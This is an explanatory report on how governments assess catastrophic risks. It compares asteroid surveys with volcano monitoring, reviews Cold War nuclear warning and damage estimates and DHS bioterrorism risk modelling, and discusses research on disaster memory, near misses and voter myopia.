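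The system still had gaps. The radar specialist Lance Benner told Borzych that the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico would probably have settled the question early on, but it had collapsed in 2020. The remaining suitable radar, at Goldstone in California, could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December, before anyone had reason to give the asteroid priority. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) listed Goldstone's main antenna as under maintenance.

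### How much of the sky's danger astronomers have found

NASA has passed the 1998 goal. In an undated tally, it lists 874 asteroids more than one kilometre wide and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered, so astronomers have found about 95 percent. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) puts the share at more than 95 percent, and *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) at 90 to 95 percent.

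Progress on the 2005 goal is slower. The auditors reported that NASA had found 24 percent of objects 140 metres or wider by September 2014 and 45 percent by April 2025. At that pace, it would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, gave the figure as about 40 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026). The share hasn't necessarily fallen, because the total number of objects is an estimate. Astronomers have found only about a tenth of objects between 45 and 140 metres, the range that includes 2024 YR4.

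NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope should shorten the search for hazardous asteroids. Its launch is planned for September 2027 (Universe Today, *The Asteroid Hunter*), and NASA has formally committed to launching it by June 2028. The telescope will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it can find dark ones and search closer to the Sun. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and hopes for 90 percent within twelve. If it launches on time and takes all twelve years, NASA will meet the goal set in 2005 in 2039, nineteen years late.

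Simulations in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) suggest that the new Rubin Observatory in Chile will detect 72 percent of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres during its ten-year survey.

### What volcanologists can and can't see

Large eruptions throw sulphur high into the atmosphere. Some of it falls with the snow on Greenland and Antarctica and leaves a spike in a layer of ice that scientists can date. They estimate that there were 97 eruptions of this class in the past 60,000 years, according to the University of Cambridge. That is an average of one every 619 years, close to the 625 years that Mani and Cassidy use.

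This frequency is twice the earlier estimate, which is a reason for some caution. Sulphur is also an imperfect guide to an eruption's size, since some magmas contain much more of it than others. At the older rate, the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption within a century would be about 8 percent instead of 15, which would still make it one of the likelier global disasters.

The ice is much less informative about where the eruptions happened. Scientists know the locations of only a handful of the 97, so dozens of volcanoes capable of eruptions this large may be unidentified. Cassidy thinks researchers have missed even fairly recent eruptions because they have taken too few cores from lake beds and the sea floor, particularly in Southeast Asia.

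Volcano observatories watch particular volcanoes for earthquakes, swelling ground and escaping gas so that they can warn people nearby. Only 27 percent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer near them, and only a third of those data are in the global database of volcanic unrest. Volcanologists have been asking for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than twenty years. Einat Lev, a Columbia University researcher who had no part in Mani and Cassidy's work, told Eos for its article *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes* that such missions would be a "game changer". She said volcanoes can change over decades or within weeks, and a satellite would observe them more continuously.

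No institution is responsible for tracing the missing eruptions to their volcanoes, keeping a worldwide estimate of the chance of another, or tracking how one would affect harvests and trade. The closest equivalent is the American assessment made every ten years under the 2022 act. The research organisation RAND carried out the first in 2024. A national observatory might give excellent warning of an eruption on its own territory, but the worst effects of a magnitude 7 eruption could be failed harvests in countries that have no observatories because they have no volcanoes.

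### Testing the comparison

In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Cassidy and Mani argued that governments spend heavily on asteroids and almost ignore giant eruptions.

An estimate in *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* supports their claim that an eruption is hundreds of times more likely than an impact by a one-kilometre asteroid. It puts the interval between impacts of that size at roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 years, so an eruption every 625 years is between 160 and 1,600 times as frequent. Even the much smaller asteroids in the 2005 goal hit less often than giant volcanoes erupt. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates the yearly chance of an impact by an object over 140 metres at 9.1 in 100,000, or about once in 11,000 years. A magnitude 7 eruption is about 18 times as likely, and most of those asteroid impacts would be regional disasters.

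Those frequencies describe the whole population of asteroids, including those astronomers have already found and know will miss. If 95 percent of the large ones have been catalogued and the rest have similar orbits, the yearly chance that one of the rest hits Earth is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20 million. The eruption is then thousands of times as likely. Comets add somewhat to the chance of an impact, because they can arrive from the outer Solar System with little warning. The asteroid search still had value, because before it nobody could have ruled out a large asteroid already on course to hit Earth within decades.

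The assumption that both would do equal harm is weaker. The eruption of 1815 caused famines and epidemics but did not bring down civilisation, while astronomers treat a diameter of one kilometre as the threshold for an asteroid to cause a global catastrophe. Even if the asteroid killed ten times as many people, the eruption's expected loss would still be 16 to 160 times the asteroid's, before allowing for the asteroids already found.

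The spending comparison is less fair. Mani said "hundreds of millions of dollars" a year go to asteroids, but the university's account gives no figure for volcanoes. Cassidy told Eos that volcanoes get "next to nothing". NASA's planetary defence budget in 2023 was $135.5 million, so spending would reach "hundreds of millions" only in a more expensive year or if other space agencies' budgets were included. The $300 million cited in Eos was the cost of a single mission. "Next to nothing" can't include the national volcano observatories, which governments pay for every year.

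Comparing spending on events of similar size is a fairer test. Governments pay to monitor both asteroids and volcanoes that could cause regional disasters, and most new asteroid money now goes to this work, since NEO Surveyor's main task is to find objects of 140 metres and up. NASA has nearly finished its search for asteroids large enough to cause a global disaster, but nobody has begun an equivalent search for volcanoes. Cassidy and Mani probably exaggerate the gap in total spending, but they are right about the gap for the largest eruptions.

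### Why the two hazards fared differently

Vivid images don't fully explain why asteroids are watched more closely than volcanoes, because volcanoes produce them too. Congress acted on asteroids after the pictures from Jupiter, and in a 2023 Pew survey cited by the auditors, six in ten Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA. The eruption in Tonga in January 2022 was the largest that instruments had ever recorded, and Mani called it "the volcanic equivalent of an asteroid just missing the Earth". But neither that eruption nor the Icelandic ash cloud of 2010, which grounded flights across Europe, led to a global watch.

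The prospect of a remedy matters more, even though governments had none when they started looking for asteroids. NASA first changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, when it crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, 24 years after Congress set the first survey goal. It still has no deflection craft ready to launch. But even in 1998, a survey offered the prospect of decades of warning, which would leave time to build one. Nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Cassidy and Mani want research into manipulating magma and countering the particles that cause volcanic cooling, but both ideas are at an early stage. Governments could still prepare for the consequences, for example by storing food, so the lack of a way to prevent eruptions is a poor reason not to assess them.

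Asteroids are also easier to count, and governments can use the count to judge whether an impact is coming. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually rule out an impact for a century. Geologists can identify a dangerous volcano without knowing whether it will erupt next year or in 10,000 years. This difference probably explains why asteroid monitoring is so precise, but it doesn't explain why volcanoes have no global watch, since national assessments regularly include space weather even though nobody can list future solar storms.

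NASA had the telescopes and the specialists in orbits, and it could search the whole sky without another country's permission. By contrast, no national geological agency has a strong reason to pay for a worldwide survey of volcanoes. Even so, NASA might have done much less if left to itself. Its Office of Inspector General found that planetary defence had long been at a disadvantage inside the agency because the science division preferred exploration to applied work.

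The survey targets seem to have made the biggest difference, because outsiders could check them. After NASA fell behind on the 2005 goal, its auditors recommended in 2020 that it ask Congress for the money to finish, and NASA later committed funding to NEO Surveyor. In 2022 Congress told the agency to give the telescope priority and to report every year until it reached 90 percent. No legislature has set a comparable target for volcanoes, but one could, for example, give geologists until 2040 to locate the sources of 90 percent of the 97 eruptions in the record.

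## Assessments of attacks by an enemy

Unlike an asteroid, an enemy can react if it suspects it is being watched. It can hide its preparations, change its plans or pick another target, so intelligence agencies can't treat attacks as events that happen at a steady rate. They assess whether an enemy could carry out an attack (its capability) and whether it means to (its intent).

### Capability and intent

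Neither the ability to attack nor the intent is enough alone to make an enemy a threat. France has nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, but Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, did not mention France when she presented the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) in March 2026, presumably because American officials don't think France wants to use them against the United States. A terrorist group may want to kill millions of people but have no means of doing it.

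A state's capability is usually easier to judge than its intentions. Missiles and submarines take years to build and are hard to hide completely, while a leader can decide on war in a day and tell almost no one. Analysts therefore often describe what a state could do without predicting what it will decide. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told the Senate intelligence committee that Iran had technology it could use to begin developing an intercontinental missile before 2035, if it chose to. She assessed China's capability and intentions toward Taiwan separately, saying that China is developing the ability to seize the island by force but probably prefers to gain it peacefully.

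Analysts' mistakes tend to be about an enemy's intent. Several weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, American warning officers reported that Soviet forces were ready to intervene if the Kremlin thought it necessary, but they could not say whether the forces would do so. According to Davis's essay for intelligence officers, *A Watchman for All Seasons*, some analysts argued strongly that the Soviets would hold back for fear of world disapproval. Davis thought the warning was about as good as anyone could expect.

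### How the agencies reach a joint judgement

The most formal joint judgement is the National Intelligence Estimate, which usually addresses one question, such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Officers of the National Intelligence Council, which works for all the agencies, draft the text. Analysts from each agency then go through it together, and the heads of the agencies approve it. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent. The system dates from 1950, the year the Korean War began.

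The ATA presents the agencies' joint view of many dangers at once. The 2026 edition focuses on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Gabbard told the Senate and House committees that she was giving the agencies' views, not her own.

Gabbard began her speech with migration across the Mexican border, drug cartels and Islamist terrorism. These dangers are already doing harm, and fentanyl alone still kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. She then turned to missiles that can reach the United States, whose number the intelligence agencies expect to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. She covered the spread of nuclear weapons and the growth of chemical and biological warfare capabilities in a single sentence. The order followed the president's strategy, so a danger's place in the speech is little guide to its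 expected loss. She gave no probability for a nuclear war and no estimate of how many people it would kill.

Judgements of intent are also easy to slant. In the prepared text that ODNI released, Gabbard was to say that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's uranium enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. In the speech she gave, while the two countries were at war, she left that out and said that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. Both statements could be true if Iran was repairing other facilities, but they give very different impressions of what Iran wanted.

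Outside critics mostly want more coverage of enemies. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) argues that the agencies underestimated cyber attacks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. Montgomery and Yang work for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on both. By contrast, the assessment's foreword, quoted in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026), cautions against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States.

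### The weekly watch for a Soviet attack

During the Cold War, two American government bodies assessed the danger of a nuclear attack. The Watch Committee looked for signs that an attack was coming, and the Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated what an attack would do.

Officials were still negotiating the Watch Committee's charter when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and took most of them by surprise. Within weeks a committee drawn from several agencies was meeting every week, according to *Warning Intelligence* by Cynthia Grabo, who worked for the committee throughout its 25 years. The committee's permanent staff, the National Indications Center, had 25 members when Patton described the system from the inside in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*.

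The staff worked from lists of indicators, which were major steps that the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready to fight. Evidence that it was taking one of these steps was called an indication. The staff sorted the indicators into four stages, from long-term military building, which a country might do without having decided on war, to actions so urgent and costly that they implied a decision to attack. Diplomats in Moscow could look for everyday evidence, such as closed underground stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which might confirm that the city was preparing for bombs.

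From Friday to Monday the staff and the agencies screened the week's information. Each agency held its own preliminary meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee of senior intelligence officers reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and wrote its conclusions at the table. Its members cleared these with the heads of their agencies the same afternoon and sent them to officials around the world. The full report followed on Friday. Patton admitted that the routine was ponderous, but it gave the agencies practice in settling disagreements, and in one crisis the White House had a conclusion less than an hour after the committee was summoned.

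Patton wanted warning officers to assume that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to attack and would try to achieve complete surprise. Davis called the warning analyst an advocate of the worst possible situation. This pessimism was meant to correct the habit of explaining danger away, but officers still had to avoid raising false alarms. In the year before the Korean War, analysts had repeatedly warned about North Korea, and each time the troop movements had turned out to be exercises. What counted as normal also kept changing. After 1967 the Soviet navy kept a squadron in the Mediterranean year-round, and a presence that had once been alarming became routine.

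Missiles made enemy attacks harder to assess. An attack with bombers and armies would need weeks of visible preparation, but Davis thought an attack with missiles alone might give almost no sign beforehand.

In the CIA's *Revitalizing the USIB Watch Mechanism* (1974), officers who had taken part in the committee's work called for an urgent overhaul and wanted the committee to concentrate on direct threats, especially from the Soviet Union and China. The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) adds that the reports had tended towards the least that all the agencies could accept, because every agency had to agree. On 3 March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts took over the watch from the old system. The staff planned to report monthly, and it could publish its own interpretation and note disagreements.

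Nobody can say how well the Watch Committee would have warned of a Soviet attack, since none came. Its history does support the idea that governments give steady attention to enemies, because senior officers met every week for 25 years about a catastrophe that had never happened. But they began in earnest only after a surprise in Korea, less than nine years after Pearl Harbor, so experience also played a part.

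### Estimating the damage of a nuclear war

President Eisenhower wanted to know what a nuclear war would do to the United States. A temporary committee first estimated the damage in 1953 and described its figures as approximations that held under one set of conditions, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*. The permanent Net Evaluation Subcommittee followed in 1955.

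The Net Evaluation Subcommittee had nearly all the features of a full standing assessment. Eisenhower's directive, *A Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (National Security Council, 1958), required a report by 15 November each year on a hypothetical war about three years in the future. It named the members, who included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of central intelligence, and required them to put dissents in footnotes. To retain experience, it limited turnover among the officers on loan from the armed services and the CIA to half in any one year. The president approved the assumptions about how the war began and decided who could read the report.

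The findings in the table come from the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), which published summaries of the reports.

| Report | War described | Americans killed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet attack in 1960 | 46 or 85 million, depending on air defences | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | Soviet attack in 1961 | 50 million | Balance of strength favours the US |
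| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, US forces on alert | 60 million within a year | Soviet Union suffers more |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48–71 million | Destruction almost too great to assess |
| 1962 | War in Vietnam spreads in 1965 | Millions | Balance favours the US |
| 1963 | Either side strikes first, 1964–68 | "High casualties" | Neither side escapes severe damage |

In the 1958 scenario, more than a quarter of all Americans and 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China died. The true toll could have been even higher, because the summaries rarely mention mass fires, which can destroy much more than the blast does.

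Few people saw these reports, but those who did could act on them. After the 1958 briefing, Eisenhower asked which Soviet targets would best deter an attack, and the resulting study led to the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan in 1960. President Kennedy concluded from the 1963 report that the two countries had reached a stalemate and that striking first no longer offered an advantage.

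The 1963 report was the last annual estimate. The National Security Archive suggests that policymakers had grown used to the same terrible result every year and wanted studies of how to manage a crisis instead. That was a reasonable ground for stopping, because they would have learned little from another estimate. The subcommittee survived until early 1965. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told President Johnson that Pentagon offices were already doing the same work better. James Goodby, who had helped to write the subcommittee's final report, instead recalled that McNamara became "visibly angry" at the briefing, which implied that defending Western Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder than McNamara had claimed. Goodby was speaking fifty years later and guessing at a motive, but the two accounts are compatible, because McNamara's dislike of the report could have led him to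 judge the subcommittee redundant.

The subcommittee estimated how much harm a war would do, but not how likely one was. The Watch Committee judged whether an attack was coming soon, not the chance of a war in a given year. Neither had the task of combining harm and probability into an expected loss, so a president could learn how many Americans would die in a war and whether one seemed close, but not how the danger compared with others.

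### Bioterrorism and the attacker who adapts

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to estimate both parts for biological terrorism. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered it to assess biological threats every two years, and DHS completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. A contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, ranked 28 agents: 27 natural pathogens and a drug-resistant form of anthrax.

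Battelle used an event tree, a method that engineers also apply to nuclear reactors. Each branch is a step in an attack, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining it or picking a target. Experts on biological weapons gave each step a probability, and computer models estimated the casualties. In simplified form, the risk from an agent is

risk = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × harm

where the p's are the probabilities of the steps in one scenario, each given the steps before it, and the sum covers every scenario that uses the agent.

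At DHS's request, outside experts reviewed its bioterrorism risk assessment. In the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), they objected to mathematical mistakes and to models far more detailed than the data could support. Their main criticism was that the assessment used fixed probabilities for the attacker's choices. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) explained the problem on behalf of five of the committee's members in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Unlike a reactor valve, which fails at random, a terrorist looks at the defences and chooses the attack that best serves their purpose. The analysis should therefore work out what the attacker would choose instead of taking a fixed probability as an input.

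An assessment can overstate the value of a defense if it assumes that the enemy won't respond to it. Suppose, for example, that an attack with pathogen A would kill 10,000 people and one with pathogen B 8,000, and experts think terrorists would choose A 80 percent of the time. The expected toll of an attack is 9,600. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts deaths from A to 1,000. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 2,400, so the vaccine saves 7,200 lives per attack. If the terrorists learn about the vaccine and switch to B, the toll falls only to 8,000, and the vaccine saves 1,600.

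Parnell and colleagues also argued from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They said experts would have given each of al-Qaeda's choices a low probability, and multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing because an event tree adds up all the scenarios, and the total can be large even though any single scenario is improbable when described in enough detail.

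The committee proposed three kinds of model for calculating the attacker's best move. In one, the government invests in defences, the attacker responds to the defences it sees, and the government then reacts with whatever it has bought.

In a reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. It argued that the committee's models assumed an attacker who always knew which choice would kill the most people, although even the US government could not always predict that. DHS said a realistic model would need data on what terrorists believed would happen, which nobody had. It added that a simpler method had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its ranking, that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and that the same committee had earlier called the method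 "adequate but incomplete".

DHS had a reasonable case for using its ranking to describe the danger at the time, because an analyst who knows a terrorist group well can allow for its cunning when estimating what it will do. But the government wanted the assessment to guide spending on defences, and a probability estimated before a defence is bought can't show how attackers would respond to that defence. Assuming an all-knowing attacker gives a useful upper limit for that purpose, though not a forecast.

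DHS and the committee also disagreed about whether to report absolute risks. DHS published each agent's risk only as a share of the total, because its readers in the White House wanted to know how the agents ranked. The committee thought this concealed essential information. Readers couldn't use the shares to compare bioterrorism with a nuclear attack or a natural epidemic, although DHS said it could easily restore the absolute figures. In October 2008, when the final review was public, DHS (2008) promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

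### From a ranking to a stockpile

The ranking mattered because it led to funding. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004 to pay for vaccines, drugs and tests that had few other buyers. The government can't start buying a countermeasure under the act until the homeland security secretary issues a material threat determination, a formal finding that an agent threatens the population enough to affect national security. The first four determinations covered anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear devices, according to The Pink Sheet's *BioShield Starts Process For Countermeasure Acquisition For Four Bioterror Threats*.

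An archived federal web page, *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, describes the procedure as of 2020. For the highest-ranked agents, DHS models a highly plausible attack, including the weather, and estimates how many people it would expose. The health department works out how many would fall ill and whether a good countermeasure exists. If none does, the two departments can ask the White House budget office to release the money. By 2020 DHS was also assessing chemical, radiological and nuclear terrorism, and combining all of them in one assessment.

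Few assessments are linked so directly to spending, but the link makes the list of threats rigid. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, an opinion piece, criticizes the law for tying hundreds of millions of dollars a year to a "narrow, outdated list". Officials have since found a partial way around this. Under *PHEMCE High-Priority Threats* (2024), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, the officials who coordinate countermeasures can name priority threats without a finding from DHS.

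The government's priorities for medical countermeasures now extend well beyond terrorism. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) includes accidents and new natural diseases among the threats, and pandemic influenza is its largest item. It estimates the need for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion, about twice what the government would spend if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026.

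### Accidents, escalation and dangers without an enemy

An assessment of an enemy's capability and intent covers what the enemy might choose to do. A war could also have started by mistake, and the search for hostile intent could have made a mistake more likely. Patton wanted officers to consider every Soviet military exercise as a possible rehearsal for an attack. He believed discussion between the agencies would prevent false alarms, and thought it had reduced them in practice. But the American war plan included an option to strike first if leaders had warning of a Soviet attack, and the National Security Archive points out that a strike based on a false warning would have been catastrophic. By the 1970s satellites gave about 25 minutes' notice of incoming missiles, which was enough time to launch before the missiles landed but left very little time to discover an error. The danger lay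 partly in America's own warning system, and the directive to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee did not cover false warnings.

Officials did consider escalation that neither side wanted. The scenario in the 1962 report began with a regional war in Vietnam, and the two sides reasoned their way, step by step, into destroying each other's cities. When Kennedy's advisers discussed the stalemate in 1963, General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, said that nuclear war was impossible if rational men controlled governments. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was less sure. He argued that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might push the other too far. In 2026 the agencies still called an "escalatory spiral" the most dangerous threat from Russia. But they report on foreign governments, and a spiral depends just as much on what the United States does.

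Dangers that involve no enemy get the least assessment. Grabo wrote that natural disasters were not the responsibility of the intelligence services, and the bioterrorism assessment covered only deliberate releases, although a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can kill just as many people. Gabbard did tell senators in 2026 that humans must stay in control of AI, a concern about machines as well as rivals. Her prepared text also had a sentence on infectious diseases spreading from Africa to new regions, but she left it out when she spoke.

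## How disasters and near misses change what governments assess

In April 2010 ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded flights across Europe. Scientists had warned about such an eruption, and a British government panel had examined the danger in 2005, but officials did not add volcanoes to the National Risk Register until 2012. Iceland's volcanoes had not become more dangerous in the meantime. Psychologists and economists have studied why people respond to a disaster after doing little about earlier warnings. Most of their subjects were students, homeowners and voters, so the findings apply to officials only by analogy.

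### Judging by what comes to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. K is more often the third letter of an English word than the first, but most people think the opposite because words like "kitchen" are easier to recall than words like "ask". The habit usually works because people remember common things more easily, but it misleads them when an event is memorable for some other reason, such as being recent or having been on television.

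Availability explains why people overrate the disaster they have just seen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) helps to explain why they underrate disasters they haven't seen. In the experiment, 100 students at an Israeli university chose repeatedly between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see what each paid out, and then chose one to play for real money.

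In one problem, which was much like deciding whether to buy insurance, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. All the differences were in the direction one would expect if experience led people to give rare outcomes too little weight.

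Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed each button about seven times, which leaves a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10 percent probability. Overall, 78 percent of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Critics replied that sampling error might explain the whole effect, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that it explained only part. The dispute hardly matters for governments, because they can't choose to draw a bigger sample. The experiment counted outcomes with probabilities of up to 20 percent as rare, and most disasters are much less likely than that.

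### What a career can teach

If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an official has about a 74 percent chance (0.99^30) of never seeing one in a 30-year career, and a 97 percent chance of never seeing one during three years in a post.

Nearly all officials who relied only on their own careers would badly misjudge the chance of a disaster. About 74 percent of them would see no disaster and put the chance at zero. Another 22 percent would see exactly one and put it at 1 in 30, more than three times the true chance.

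Someone who combined the same experience with earlier knowledge would change their mind much less. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution. A Beta(1, 99) distribution has an average of 1 percent and carries as much weight as 100 years of records with one disaster in them. New years simply add to the record:

estimate = (1 + disasters seen) / (100 + years observed)

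| In 30 years | Estimate from the career alone | Estimate with earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0% | 1/130, or 0.8% |
| One disaster | 3.3% | 2/130, or 1.5% |

Over a career without a disaster, the estimated annual probability should fall from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent. Over a career with one disaster, it should rise to about 1.5 percent. Over the five years that the British register uses for hazards, those estimates become 3.8 and 7.5 percent, which fall in neighbouring likelihood bands. On these figures, one disaster would justify moving a risk up one band, but it wouldn't explain why the risk was missing from the register the year before.

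The estimate should also fall slowly. If the disaster happened in the thirtieth year and nine years then passed without another, the estimate would fall only from 1.54 to 1.44 percent.

### How quickly people forget a flood

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) tracked flood insurance policies across the United States before and after large regional floods. In communities that had been hit, the number of policies per person was 8 percent higher in the year of the flood than in the year before it, and 9 percent higher a year later. The increase then began to shrink, and after nine years it had disappeared.

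Homeowners had little reason to change their minds. Most communities already had decades of flood records and detailed public maps, and the federal government, which sets the price of the insurance, doesn't raise it for people whose homes have flooded. The 9 percent is a rise in policies, so it can't be compared directly with a change in someone's estimate of the risk, but the rates of decline can be compared. After nine years, a careful observer would have kept nearly all of the increase in their estimate, whereas the number of policies had fallen back to its earlier level.

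Gallagher tried to reproduce the pattern with a Beta model like the one above, using county flood records back to 1958. The model could not match both the jump and the fast decline when it gave every past flood the same weight, but it did better when it gave older floods less weight. For example, if each year's evidence counted 80 percent as much as the next year's, a flood would keep 13 percent of its original weight after nine years.

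A community's memory of a flood can fade even if no individual forgets it, because people move. A model in which residents knew only about floods since they arrived could also match the pattern, with 5.5 percent of people moving each year. In the direct evidence, insurance coverage fell back faster in growing communities, as this explanation predicts, but counties with many newcomers did not show the stronger reaction to floods that it also predicts. If turnover does matter, government departments should be prone to the same problem, since an official who is new to managing a risk may know nothing about the last emergency.

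News coverage also had an effect. People in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flood's victims did. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded county's history was unlike their own, so they were probably responding to the coverage rather than to what the flood implied about their own risk.

Historical evidence suggests that people can remember disasters somewhat longer when deciding where to live. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 Czech settlements founded over nine centuries, during which the region had seven extreme floods. In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the nearest river or stream. In the next 25 years, they founded them at about the earlier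 height again. Fanta and colleagues concluded that memory of the floods depended on living witnesses.

The result has other possible explanations. The founders may have remembered the flood and decided that having water nearby every day was worth a disaster every century or two. The move uphill was also larger in the comparison region than along the Vltava, the river at the centre of the study, which is odd if fear of the Vltava's floods was the cause. News of the floods may have reached the comparison region, or something else may have led settlers to move uphill as well.

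Written and physical reminders may help people remember a disaster for longer. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years, only one of which, the Magdalena Flood, remained in public memory. One possible reason is that local authorities and residents in German areas put up flood marks and plaques on well-known buildings. A standing assessment could also help preserve the memory of a disaster if someone reads it.

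### When a near miss makes people less careful

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not, usually because of luck. Near misses should be useful evidence because they are more common than disasters. Suppose three hurricanes approach a city in 30 years, each with a one-in-three chance of hitting it, and all three turn away. On average, three such storms would have produced one disaster, and the chance of all three missing was only about 30 percent.

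People often feel safer after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that this happens because organisations learn from obvious failures but count near misses as successes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, applied the idea to natural hazards. Newswise reported that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after experiencing a near miss. This suggests that expertise alone doesn't protect governments from the same mistake.

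People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about evacuating a house, taking a cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig with a storm approaching. *Close encounters*, Dillon's later explanation of the research, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as disasters they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as disasters that almost happened. A resilient near miss makes people less likely to prepare, but reminding them how close the harm came counteracts this. Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how bad people expect the event to be and have little effect on how likely they think it is.

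Governments may be more likely to set up a standing assessment after an event that does visible harm. NASA created a planetary defence office within three years of the Chelyabinsk asteroid explosion, which did visible harm. No global volcano watch followed the far more powerful eruption in Tonga, which killed few people. But two cases are weak evidence, and NASA's auditors also contributed to the office's creation.

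Evidence from real evacuations is less gloomy than evidence from the scenarios. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina. Some of them had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but it struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave.

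Organisations can also learn to recognise near misses. Peter Madsen and colleagues examined anomalies during NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, as Design World reported. When leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, the agency was more likely to treat a near miss as a warning and less likely to count it as a success. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen thought that leaders had to act on what they said, because employees notice what managers really value. A fixed rule may work even better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's mood. For example, NASA must report an asteroid with a 1 percent chance of impact, even though it will almost certainly miss.

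Tinsley has since written that near misses come before many, if not most, man-made disasters. That doesn't mean most near misses lead to disasters. Investigators look for warning signs after something has gone wrong, and nobody reviews the much larger number of near misses that led to nothing. If an office treated every near miss as an alarm, its staff would soon be as tired as the American analysts who had repeatedly warned about North Korea before 1950.

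### Voters pay for relief

Politicians have their own reasons to wait for a disaster before acting. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They examined changes within each county and controlled for its previous vote, because presidents had sent more relief to counties that supported them.

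Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparation, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. The party could expect to gain about 0.8 percentage points in a county where it raised relief from $1 to $10 per person. A separate national estimate found that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparation prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year term and was worth about $15 in all. Yet the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation. The estimates are averages over past projects, and additional projects might do less good.

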